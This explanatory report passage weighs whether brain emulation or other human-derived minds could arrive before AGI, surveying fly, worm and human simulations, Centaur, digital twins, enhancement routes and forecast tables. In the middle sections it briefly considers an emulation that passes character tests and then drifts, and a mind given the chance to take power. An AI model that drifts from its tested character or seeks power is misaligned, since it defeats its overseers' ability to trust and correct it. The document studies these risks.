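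Shiu's team had to tune only one number, a scale that applied to every synapse in the brain. They set it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, the neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. They compared the model's predictions about feeding and grooming with experiments, including some in which researchers silenced particular neurons in real flies or switched them on with light. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model was right on 91% of 164 predictions. Nobody could fit that many results by adjusting one number, so this is good evidence that the wiring alone determines much of what a simple circuit does.

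But feeding and grooming were among the best-understood circuits in the fly, and the model leaves out a lot. Its neurons fire only when stimulated, whereas many real neurons fire spontaneously. It has no gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells), and it treats dopamine and serotonin as simple "on" signals, when in a real brain they can change how whole circuits behave. It has no body and can't learn, and Schons notes that the simulated fly doesn't fly, socialise or sing.

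BAAIWorm, also from 2024, simulates 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in much finer detail, with 14 kinds of ion channel, and connects them to a virtual body with 96 muscles. Sensory signals from the simulated surroundings drive the neurons, the neurons drive the muscles, and the worm crawls in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical that attracts it. The model leaves out more than half of the nervous system, nearly everything else worms do, and neuropeptides, which are small signalling proteins that real worms use heavily and that no worm simulation yet includes.

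BAAIWorm's developers checked only five of its neurons against direct electrical recordings. They had a program adjust the properties of its synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, rather than measuring those properties. Many different settings can produce similar activity, so a good match doesn't show that the program found the worm's own settings. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, a model tuned this way could be a simulation of the worm without being an emulation of it.

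The same problem affects demonstrations of fly brains in virtual bodies. Engineers have built very detailed virtual flies. One walks, turns sharply in flight and steers through winding trenches like a real fly, but it is controlled by an ordinary artificial neural network that learned by trial and error and by imitating real flies, not by a model of a fly's brain. Another, NeuroMechFly, has gone some way towards combining a virtual body with a brain model. It uses a model of part of the fly's visual system, constrained by real wiring, to help it follow another fly.

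Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that a virtual fly is running on a fly's brain. The evidence would be stronger if silencing a particular neuron had the same effect on the virtual fly's behaviour as on a real fly's, across many behaviours that the developers hadn't tuned the model to produce. It would help if outsiders ran such tests, because Shiu led the development of the fly model, co-authored the 2025 report and holds equity in the company Eon Systems, as Zanichelli and colleagues disclose.

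The largest simulation, from Fudan University in China, has 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain. It ran on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of normal speed, taking ten hours to simulate about five minutes. In one important respect it is further from being an emulation than the fly model is, because nobody has a human wiring diagram to put into it. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own brains, and MRI is far too coarse to show individual neurons. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain. The simulation showed that computers can run a network of roughly that size, though slowly. But there is no reason to expect a network with guessed connections to think, even on a faster computer.

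Schons therefore argues that brain emulation is held back mainly by a lack of data, not computing power. A study of worms gives a sense of how much data might be needed. Researchers trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the worms' brain activity about 20 steps ahead, or roughly 15 seconds. From the rate at which the predictions improved with more data, they estimated that predicting 180 steps ahead, or about two minutes, would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. These networks did not use information about how the worms' neurons are wired together. A model built on a connectome might need far less data, which is one reason to want the zebrafish map.

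### Why learning is the hardest part

The largest gap in this work is in the update rules, which describe how synapses change. Engineers usually fix an artificial neural network's connections after training it, whereas a brain's synapses keep changing for as long as it is working. Most existing brain models, including BAAIWorm, keep their synapses fixed.

If someone told a frozen emulation the name of her new neighbour, the neurons that represent the name might keep firing for a while, so she could repeat it. Once that activity died down, her brain would be unchanged and she wouldn't remember being told. By the memo's estimate, a frozen emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. It could still meet Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard for an emulation, which doesn't include learning, but it couldn't carry out a week of safety research.

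Synapses change at several speeds. Some changes in strength last from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds. Others develop over minutes or hours, and over days and weeks neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. Neuroscientists understand the slower changes least, because they depend on which genes are active in the cell and which proteins it is making.

Changes in synapses are also very difficult to measure. To see how a synapse changes in a day, a researcher would want to examine it in molecular detail, let the animal go about its life, and then examine it again. Electron and expansion microscopy work only on dead tissue, so they provide a single snapshot of each brain. Researchers can take repeated measurements from brain tissue in a dish, but the rules they find there may not hold in a brain that is seeing, moving and sleeping. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial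 datasets on how synapses change in zebrafish larvae, one of the best-recorded animals.

The difficulty would matter less if approximate rules were good enough, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives reasons to doubt that they are. People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still talk and think, which suggests that moment-to-moment brain activity tolerates errors, but learning seems more delicate. Benzodiazepines, a common class of sedatives, impair memory formation, and poor sleep, stress and hormones also affect learning, all through molecules that current models of synaptic change don't represent.

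An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might be like someone on long-term medication, recognisably the same person but with altered emotions and habits of learning. With worse rules, it could drift into states that no living brain can reach. This complicates the safety case, because an emulation could pass every test of character on its first day and gradually become someone else. Its developers would have to observe it for months before trusting it to run for that long.

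One way to work out the update rules would be to grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in a known way, stop them at a chosen moment, and read out their molecular state. Each neuron would take one to three months to mature and would supply a single measurement. The memo's rough estimate is $100 million for a million measurements and $5–10 billion for a hundred million. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed. The alternative is to simulate synapses molecule by molecule, but with current methods each measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. It seems plausible that people differ mostly in their wiring and much less in their update rules, in which case the field would have to pay most of this cost only once.

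Small animals could provide a much cheaper test. Worms learn to seek out smells they associate with food, and zebrafish larvae learn to ignore a repeated stimulus. If a model built from an untrained animal's wiring learned the same lesson at about the same rate as the animal, and still remembered it a day later, that would be the first real evidence that the modellers had the learning rules right.

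### Whose brain would it be?

Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers can't get enough data from any one individual and will have to pool recordings from many. A human emulation built this way would at best reach the "species generic" level in Sandberg and Bostrom's ranking, and would not have any real person's memories.

In one mouse study, pooling recordings from eight animals improved predictions of activity in the visual cortex. The network had a shared core and a separate set of outputs for each mouse, and it predicted better than networks trained on one mouse at a time. In zebrafish, a first attempt to improve predictions for one larva by training on two others failed, although a single attempt doesn't prove much.

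Pooling wiring data from different individuals is more questionable. The 1986 worm connectome combined several animals, including a larva and a male, but up to 40 or 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, even though worms are unusually alike. Human brains presumably differ much more, and the differences matter more because a person's memories are probably stored in them. Averaging two people's synapses would probably destroy the memories of both.

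To copy a particular person, researchers would have to scan that person's brain after death and infer from its structure and chemistry alone how each neuron had behaved. Recordings made during the person's life would provide at most a tiny fraction of the data needed. Researchers would therefore have to understand how structure relates to behaviour well enough to trust their inferences without being able to check them against the living brain. Schons treats preserving an individual's identity as a further, more speculative step and excludes it from his cost estimates.

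The safety case in Eth's version depends partly on copying unusually ethical people, which isn't possible with a generic emulation. Its developers could interview it and give it psychological tests, but it would have no life history to compare the results with, and no friends or colleagues who could tell them whether it was behaving like itself.

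## Could another human-derived route arrive sooner?

Enhancing a living person would avoid some of the hardest problems in emulation. Nobody would have to work out how neurons learn, because the person's own neurons would keep learning. Friends and colleagues could also notice if the person's character changed. Another route is software that learns to imitate people from what they say and do, without a brain scan. Such imitations already exist, whereas some kinds of human enhancement would take decades.

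### Brain implants

A brain implant picks up electrical signals from neurons, and a computer translates them into text, speech or cursor movements. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists the best data rates reported in people: 6.6 bits a second for handwriting, 8 for controlling a cursor and 13.3 for speech. Ordinary talking conveys about 39 bits a second, about three times the fastest of these rates.

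That greatly helps people who can't speak but offers little to those who can. Even a much faster implant wouldn't make its user more intelligent if it only read signals out, because a mathematician who could dictate a proof straight from her brain would still have to think of the proof.

To improve her thinking, the implant would have to send something useful back. TsviBT's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), a survey posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that nobody knows how to write a program whose output neurons could use to think better. TsviBT would instead connect brain tissue to other brain tissue, hoping that the neurons can learn to use each other's signals. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, takes up about half of a human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. This suggests that communication between distant regions matters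 a lot for intelligence. Electronic links could carry those signals faster than the brain's own fibres.

TsviBT estimates that a brain implant would probably need more than a million connections to have a major effect on problem-solving, and existing implants have fewer than 10,000. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, so simply adding more would be dangerous. Linking two people's brains might take about a hundred times fewer connections, so it could be possible sooner, but TsviBT isn't sure it would make either person much better at hard philosophical problems.

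The minimum time therefore depends on how long it takes to invent gentler electrodes, implant at least a hundred times as many, and then show in healthy volunteers that they help. No implant has raised anyone's general intelligence so far. A person with such an implant would start with their own memories and values, but an implant that can send signals into the brain can also influence it. One commenter on Bouchard's post about biological superintelligence brought up Doctor Octopus, the Spider-Man villain whose AI-controlled mechanical arms take control of him.

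### Gene editing in adults

Intelligence depends partly on many genetic variants, most with tiny effects. In principle, doctors could edit the favourable versions into an adult's brain cells. TsviBT's optimistic estimate is that this could raise IQ by at most two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points.

That would be very valuable in someone already exceptional. A researcher four standard deviations above average is roughly one person in 30,000. If a gain of two standard deviations still added up the same way at that extreme, she would become a one-in-a-billion thinker. She would already know her field, and she would be an adult with a known character whom other people had some reason to trust.

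Nobody has shown that any of this works in a person. The editing tools have to reach a huge number of cells throughout the brain, and they can damage DNA. Many of the relevant genes act while the brain is developing, so changing them later may do little. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* makes the more basic point that it is hard to find good reason to think any method will raise general intelligence at all. Developers would not have to wait for children to grow up, but they would have to solve the delivery problem and then run safety trials in healthy people.

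### Embryo selection and editing

Clinics can already test several embryos made by IVF and implant the one with the best polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. According to TsviBT, existing scores explain a little over 12% of the variation in IQ. The gain from choosing among a few siblings is small. The best of ten embryos should be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average for the group, and siblings' scores vary about 70% as much as those of the general population. A rough estimate is therefore:

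1.5 × 0.7 × √0.12 × 15 = about 5.5 IQ points

Even this is probably too high, because the scores usually predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers.

Stronger methods would build a genome with a far higher score, by editing stem cells or repeatedly selecting among cells in the lab. TsviBT calculates that a score ten standard deviations above average would raise IQ by more than 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 points. Starting from an average genome, that would produce someone at about the level of the top one in 2,000, which millions of people already reach. But TsviBT's goal is many people seven standard deviations above average, a level only one person in a trillion would reach by chance. That would take much stronger selection, more accurate scores, exceptional parents or some combination of these.

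Researchers also don't fully understand how to put the right chemical marks on the DNA of a cell grown and edited in a laboratory. These marks help determine which genes are active, and an embryo needs the right ones to develop healthily. TsviBT regards this gap in knowledge as the main bottleneck, but still thinks that germline engineering, which changes the genome a child is born with, is the route that will work.

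However quickly scientists solve this, the children will have to grow up. A child born in 2028 turns 20 in 2048, and would probably need several more years of training to do original research. That child would also almost certainly come from ordinary embryo selection, which gains only a few points, because the stronger methods aren't ready. Learning from mistakes would also be slow. In a later post, *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification*, TsviBT accepts that this route is harder to refine by trial and error than engineering methods are, and that it can benefit only future children. The same technology could reduce the risk of disease, which gives people a reason to develop it whatever happens with AI.

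Public opposition could delay germline engineering further. "Germline engineering is feasible, but society anti-wants it," according to one reply in *What does LessWrong/EA think of human intelligence*. The child can't consent, and TsviBT acknowledges many other risks. But the result would be a human being with a human childhood, which no software route can offer. The child's values would be as human as anyone's, though nobody could predict what sort of person they would become.

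### Coarse brain simulations

In a coarse simulation, modellers would leave out most of the brain's detail and try to keep enough of its organisation for the simulation to think. They might represent whole groups of neurons with a few equations. They might also train a network to predict the next moment of brain activity and behaviour from earlier moments, then let it control a virtual body. Mineault and colleagues call the trained version an embodied digital twin.

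A simpler model of the brain is attractive because it might need far less data and computing power than a whole brain emulation. Mineault and colleagues expect detailed brain simulations to be many years away and very inefficient to run. But they warn that it is hard to predict which features of the brain matter for safety, so a simpler model might leave out something crucial. They compare this to aliens copying a car without understanding it, who might reproduce every groove on a tyre but make it out of steel because they didn't realise it had to be elastic.

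An incomplete brain model could lack the parts that make a person kind. TsviBT notes that the structures beneath the cortex are especially important to values and also more varied in their physiology, so modelling them accurately would take much more scientific work. Developers in a hurry could produce a good model of the cortex and a poor model of everything that gives it humane goals. If they then adjusted the model until it performed well, the missing details would come from whatever improved its performance, rather than from growing up among other people as a person does. Eth expects this kind of partial likeness to be less safe than ordinary AI.

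No coarse simulation, including Fudan University's, has shown anything like human thought, and the models trained on recordings reproduce only limited kinds of activity. The arrival date depends on how soon modellers discover which details they can safely leave out, and nobody has a good way to estimate that.

### Training AI on people's choices

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt so far to make an AI model choose as people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices in tasks such as gambling, memorising and learning categories. They wrote each experiment out as text and trained the model to predict only the participants' responses. They added new parameters equal to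 0.15% of Llama's total, and the training took about five days on one graphics processor.

The team then tested Centaur on people whose data it hadn't seen. Its average score was equivalent to giving each choice people made a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for specialised psychological models and about 56% for the original Llama. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the team compared them. It also predicted choices better than Llama when the team changed a task's story from spaceships to magic carpets, and on a kind of logic problem left out of its training. When it played a gambling task by itself, it scored about as well as people do and explored unfamiliar options to a similar extent.

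Critics doubt that it does these tasks the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested its short-term memory and found that it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people typically manage about seven. ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025), a blog post quoting a news story in *Science*, reports that it could also be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond.

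In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur relies on shortcuts. They removed the instructions from the four tasks on which it did best, leaving only the description of what happened in each round. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four, and on two it beat them even when given only the list of buttons people had pressed. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices in regular ways, and a model can use these habits to predict choices without knowing what the task is. Xie and Zhu's *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* likewise attributes much of Centaur's advantage to such patterns.

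Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order always to choose the letter J, and Centaur's predictions didn't follow it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text still described a participant who hadn't always chosen J, so it was reasonable to predict that the person would keep ignoring the order. Centaur also did significantly worse in every altered version than in the original, so it was using some of the missing information. Liu and Ding conclude that researchers need to test such models on more unusual cases, not that the whole approach is invalid.

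### Simulating particular people

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to imitate individuals with a language model. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for two hours about their lives and opinions. To simulate one of them, the researchers gave the model the full interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to answer as that person would.

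The interview-based simulations gave the same answer as the real person to 69% of questions from a standard social survey. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time. The study's headline score of 85% is 69% divided by 81%. Simulations based only on age, gender, race and politics scored 71%. In April 2026 a revised version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, now titled *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, reported 83% for the interview-based simulations and 74% for the demographic ones, narrowing the gap from 14 percentage points to 9.

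The simulations were less impressive at predicting what people did. In games where participants divided money or decided whether to trust a stranger, simulations based on interviews didn't have a significantly lower average error than those based on demographic information alone. Of five psychology experiments, the simulations reproduced the results of the same four that the real participants did, but they exaggerated the effects, in one case making the effect about nine times as large as it was in people.

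A larger test gave more discouraging results. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built "digital twins" from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the people with their twins on 164 outcomes across 19 new studies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. A model given only a person's demographics scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The answers to the 500-plus questions therefore added almost nothing to accuracy beyond demographics.

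Peng and colleagues also measured how well the twins captured differences between people, and found an average correlation of about 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. Park's team had reported much higher correlations, but calculated them across the questions answered by each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting that most people like holidays more than taxes, whereas Peng's measure requires it to predict which people like holidays more than others do. The two studies used different data and tasks, so Peng's results don't refute Park's, but they show how easily accurate predictions about people in general can be mistaken for accurate predictions about a particular person.

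### Why matching behaviour isn't enough

Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can show the same time while working in completely different ways. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know the time, but it matters when conditions change. A power cut, for example, stops a digital clock plugged into the wall but not a wind-up one.

Like the language model trained on a diary, a model of a person can match the person's answers without working as the person does. For example, it could reproduce every survey answer about honesty without having anything that works like a conscience. There would then be little reason to trust it on very different questions. No training data can show how someone would behave with enormous speed, many copies and a chance to take power, because no human has been in that situation.

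*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it doesn't propose any mechanism for how people think and the same method could model almost any data. Binz and colleagues did find that Centaur predicted an artificial agent's choices with 35% accuracy, compared with 64% for human choices, but this may only be because it was trained on humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur's developers rely on functionalism, roughly the view that a mind is defined by what it does, without defending it. The narrower question for safety is whether Centaur has a human sort of mind, and there is little evidence that it does, even if it counts as a mind of some sort.

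Evidence from inside the model would be more convincing. After the extra training, Centaur's internal activity became better at predicting brain scans of people doing one of the tasks, although nobody had trained it on brain data. This suggests that the model and the brain represent some of the same information. It doesn't show that they use the information in the same way, let alone that the model has the same goals as people.

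### Training AI on brain recordings

Some researchers want to train AI directly on brain data. Mineault and colleagues describe this as a way to teach an AI how people reach decisions as well as what they decide. It might help most where people can't explain their reasoning, as with many moral and social judgements, or where what they say differs from what they think.

Early results concern language more than values. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) describes speech models trained to predict several people's brain activity as they listened to the same recordings. The training improved the models' predictions of brain activity by up to 50% and cut the scanning data needed from a new person by a factor of five. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers instead trained language models so that their internal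 activity matched brain activity less well, and these models did worse on language tasks than a comparison group. The resemblance to brain activity therefore seems to be connected to language ability, although the brain data were limited.

The closest attempt to train on values, a study cited by Mineault and colleagues, trained language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions and found no benefit. Mineault and colleagues suspect the study had too little data, and recommend recording each person for at least tens of hours. They also point out that behavioural data is a much cheaper alternative to brain data, and that brain scans currently yield fewer bits per second than speech.

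*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes scanning people's brains while they rate a chatbot's answers, then training the chatbot on the scans as well as the usual ratings. This could make an AI better at judging what people want. But the scans average over many thousands of neurons, and the AI would still have its own architecture and most of its original training. It would be de novo AI with some human guidance, and calling it human-derived would be a stretch.

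### Which route comes first?

The order of arrival below is a rough judgement based on the obstacles that remain. The fidelity ranking reflects how human the resulting mind would be, regardless of whether anyone should trust it.

| Route | Order of arrival | What sets the date | Fidelity to human minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI trained on choices or interviews | 1 | Exists now, with limited accuracy | 6 |
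| AI trained on brain recordings | 2 | Collecting enough data about values | 5 |
| Gene editing in adults | 3 | Delivering edits safely throughout the brain | 2 |
| Implants that raise intelligence | 4 | At least a hundred times more connections, with less damage | 3 |
| Coarse brain simulations | 5 | Learning what can be left out | 4 |
| Embryo selection and editing | 6 | About 20 years of growing up | 1 |

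The routes ranked third, fourth and fifth could easily change order, and any of them might never work. Embryo selection is last because only it has a fixed delay of two decades, although it is probably the surest way to produce a capable human mind eventually.

The early arrival of the top two is of limited use because they get most of their ability from the AI they are built on. Centaur is almost entirely Llama. A version that could outthink the best human researchers would need a base model about as capable, and by then AGI would probably already exist. For a human-derived mind that capable to arrive before AGI, its intelligence has to come from another source. That leaves the enhanced humans and the brain simulations, but none of these routes has a demonstrated method for producing superhuman researchers.

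## When do forecasters expect emulation, and when AGI?

Most forecasts put AGI at 2050 or earlier and a human brain emulation after 2060. These are middle estimates with decades of uncertainty on either side, so emulation could still come first. How likely that is depends mostly on which AGI forecast one believes.

### A model of when emulation will arrive

The most explicit forecast for emulation comes from a computer model with a median date of 2064. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) assumed that emulation needs enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, a way to scan a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. He didn't know when any of these would arrive, so he ran the model 100,000 times with randomly drawn values and examined the spread of results.

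In each run, the program picks how much detail an emulation needs, usually a level close to the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons. This determines how much computing power the emulation needs. The program then picks a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for how fast computers will get cheaper. It fits the curve to past data, and the curve eventually levels off. The hardware is ready in the year when the budget buys enough computing power.

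Serious work on scanning starts at some point in the 30 years after 2014, and a scanner typically follows about ten years later, give or take another ten. The neuroscience starts from the same date but has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg could find no good way to estimate it. Emulation arrives when the slowest of the three is ready:

T = max(T hardware, T scanning, T neuroscience)

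If one run has scanning ready in 2037, hardware in 2048 and neuroscience in 2055, emulation arrives in 2055.

In a fifth of the runs, computers never became good enough. Among the rest, a quarter had emulation by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% had it before 2040. (The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) credits the 2064 figure to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, but it comes from this later model.)

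Sandberg recommends taking the predictions with "a great deal of salt", because most of the inputs are his own guesses. Using a different set of historical computing data moves the median to 2059, and replacing the curve that levels off with a steady exponential moves it to 2115.

Hardware progress since 2014 suggests an earlier date for emulation, but slow progress in scanning suggests a later one. Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of Sandberg's runs. Zanichelli and colleagues now estimate that a moderately detailed human emulation would need a cluster about as capable as Colossus, xAI's existing supercomputer, although moving data around would still be a bottleneck. Sandberg was also counting on a shift from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort to scan whole brains. Twelve years later, a large programme at the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about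 a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. If hardware is no longer the obstacle, the date depends mostly on neuroscience, which Sandberg found hardest to predict.

### Other dates for emulation

Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, reached a similar date by a different method. They built four scenarios from their two greatest uncertainties, which were whether anyone would develop tiny probes to record neurons inside a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. In the scenario they judged most likely, emulation exists by 2063 and people use it fairly cooperatively. The most likely of four scenarios can still have a probability below one half, and the probes they had in mind don't exist yet.

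Forecasts like these may be too early. Alstott (2014) argues in *Will We Hit a Wall* that emulation depends on a large network of technologies and that most forecasts consider only a fraction of them. Any of the others could turn out to be a bottleneck. If each technology independently had an 80% chance of being ready by 2060, the chance of having all of them would be 51% if emulation needed three, but only 11% if it needed ten. Alstott thinks people could spot likely bottlenecks early, even with quite noisy forecasts, and work on those first.

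Neuroscientists expect a much longer wait. *What are memories made of* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them in 2024. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075, 50% by 2125 and 90% by 2200, and expected a worm emulation around 2045 and a mouse emulation around 2065. Fewer than one in eight of the people contacted replied, and most respondents were not specialists in emulation. On Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to make them, 173 forecasters had answered *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019) by October 2025, and their combined estimate was November 2073.

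Schons is far more optimistic. He thinks a good emulation of a fly or a larval fish could exist within three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic, with large margins of error. The mouse could cost ten times as much and take ten more years, and the human could take 20 to 50 more years, possibly until the late 2090s.

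Schons and the neuroscientists may disagree partly because they define emulation differently. The neuroscientists' survey required an emulation to behave indistinguishably from the particular brain it copies, whereas Schons expects a generic brain without anyone's memories. But he also expects a mouse emulation roughly three decades before they do, and the definitions probably don't explain that whole gap. His forecast for fly and fish emulations can be checked first. If neither exists by about 2034, his date for a human emulation should become later too.

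A few people have proposed even earlier dates. At Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human within five years. He thought every synapse could be scanned in a year for under $100 million, though on the estimates given earlier, the microscopes alone would cost many times that.

### Dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the slowest of the recent AGI forecasts, made by AI experts in April and May 2026. Metaculus forecasters expect AGI much sooner, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project forecast a narrower milestone, the automation of coding, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, gave a new estimate in October 2026, which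 Tom's Guide reports in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) includes his definition.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Commercial AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065, if it comes before 2100 |
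| Metaculus, cited by 80,000 Hours | AI that meets four conditions, including general robotic abilities | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Kokotajlo | AI that a leading company would give up all its human software engineers to keep | Median of mid-2028 |
| Hassabis, cited by Free Press Journal | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |

The experts' date is later partly because their definition is demanding. An AI that was brilliant at research but mediocre at accounting wouldn't qualify, though it could clearly matter for safety. The median expert also gave only an 80% chance that AGI would exist by 2100, and the dates in the table assume that it does. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the median from 2050 to about 2057. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had a slightly earlier median of 2047 on the same terms.

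80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus definition too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind other areas of AI, and too lenient because it doesn't require the ability to pursue long projects or any original scientific insight. The median Metaculus forecast has also changed a lot. In 2020 it put AGI 50 years away, and in the year to February 2026 the forecast date became two years later.

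Kokotajlo's milestone would probably come before AGI, so his date isn't directly comparable with the others. Three months earlier, he had said late 2029. He changed the date partly because coding AIs had improved faster than he expected, and partly because he decided that automating coding requires much less ability to handle long tasks than he had thought.

Hassabis has also changed his mind quickly. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, and in May 2026 he suggested about 2030. He still thinks AI needs to get better at learning continuously, remembering and reasoning, and he admits that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments take the technology more seriously. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks was two to three years away. The shortest forecast is from the investor Nathan Benaich,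 who predicted in his annual *State of AI Report* in October 2026 that AGI would arrive in 2027. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich doesn't define AGI, so the prediction will be hard to grade.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives some evidence about which of these groups to trust. It compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to move the slow forecasts somewhat earlier. But the comparison tests short-range predictions, and someone who correctly predicts next year's models can still misjudge how far those models are from AGI.

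### The chance that emulation comes first

Comparing the two medians isn't enough to find this chance, because an early emulation could still beat a late AGI. A better method is to divide the future into periods. For each one, multiply the chance that AGI arrives in it by the chance that emulation already exists, and then add up the results:

P(emulation first) = Σ P(AGI arrives in the period) × P(emulation already exists)

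The first table below uses the experts' slow AGI forecast. With their 80% chance of AGI this century factored in, each row has a 20% chance. The emulation figures come from Sandberg's model. For example, his curve rises from about 2% in 2039 to 20% in 2050, so the second row uses the midpoint, 11%.

| AGI arrives | Chance | Emulation already exists | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
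| 2039–2050 | 20% | 11% | 2.2% |
| 2050–2065 | 20% | 36% | 7.2% |
| 2065–2100 | 20% | 71% | 14.2% |
| Not by 2100 | 20% | 90% | 18.0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **about 42%** |

That is much higher than the medians suggest, but 32 of the 42 points come from futures in which AGI arrives in 2065 or later. Those futures are little reassurance to people who want emulation to help deal with AGI in the next few decades.

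The second table uses the faster Metaculus forecast. The published figures stop at a 50% chance of AGI, so the later dates are assumptions, based on a lognormal curve (one that rises early and has a long tail) fitted to the two known points. The curve gives a 75% chance of AGI by 2042 and a 90% chance by 2061.

| AGI arrives | Chance | Emulation already exists | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2029 | 25% | about 0% | 0.0% |
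| 2029–2033 | 25% | under 1% | 0.1% |
| 2033–2042 | 25% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 2042–2061 | 15% | 25% | 3.8% |
| After 2061 | 10% | 75% | 7.5% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **about 12%** |

Nearly all of the 12% comes from the assumed tail. If AGI arrives by 2042, emulation has almost no chance of being first.

Both totals favor emulation, because they count cases where it arrives only a week before AGI and leave out the fifth of Sandberg's runs in which it never arrived. Including those runs lowers the totals to about 33% and 10%. With the neuroscientists' dates instead of Sandberg's, the slow forecast gives about 12% and the fast one about 5%.

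Emulation has the best chance of arriving first if we combine Schons's date with the experts' AGI forecast. His date, the late 2040s, is close to their median of 2050 and to the superforecasters' 2047. If human emulation were certain to arrive in 2048, it would have about a 64% chance of arriving before AGI on the experts' forecast, and about 18% on the Metaculus one. But Schons's date is optimistic and far from certain, while the experts' median is a middle estimate. If his project took even 20 years longer, which is at the low end of his own error range, it would finish in the late 2060s, when the experts think AGI will more likely than not already exist.

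### Why the two dates are linked

The 42% is probably too high, because multiplying the chances wrongly treats the dates of AGI and emulation as independent. Respondents to a survey of 67 experts by Caviola and Saad (2025), *Futures with Digital Minds*, mentioned that AI could speed up emulation. If so, brain researchers would get less help in futures where AI progress stalls, and those futures contribute most to the 42%.

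Some forecasts for emulation may also depend on AGI arriving first and doing the work, as the shorter estimates in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* do. Those dates can't support the view that emulation will come before AGI. Sandberg's model includes no help from AGI, but the neuroscientists and Metaculus forecasters could have been imagining a future with or without it. The Metaculus forecasters, at least, don't seem to expect AGI to lead to emulation quickly. In November 2025, they gave a 1% chance that human mind uploading would happen within five years after AGI, on a question from will_aldred (2024).

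A breakthrough that brought emulation forward might also bring AGI forward. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that nobody can reach a whole emulation without first producing partial ones, which AI developers could use.

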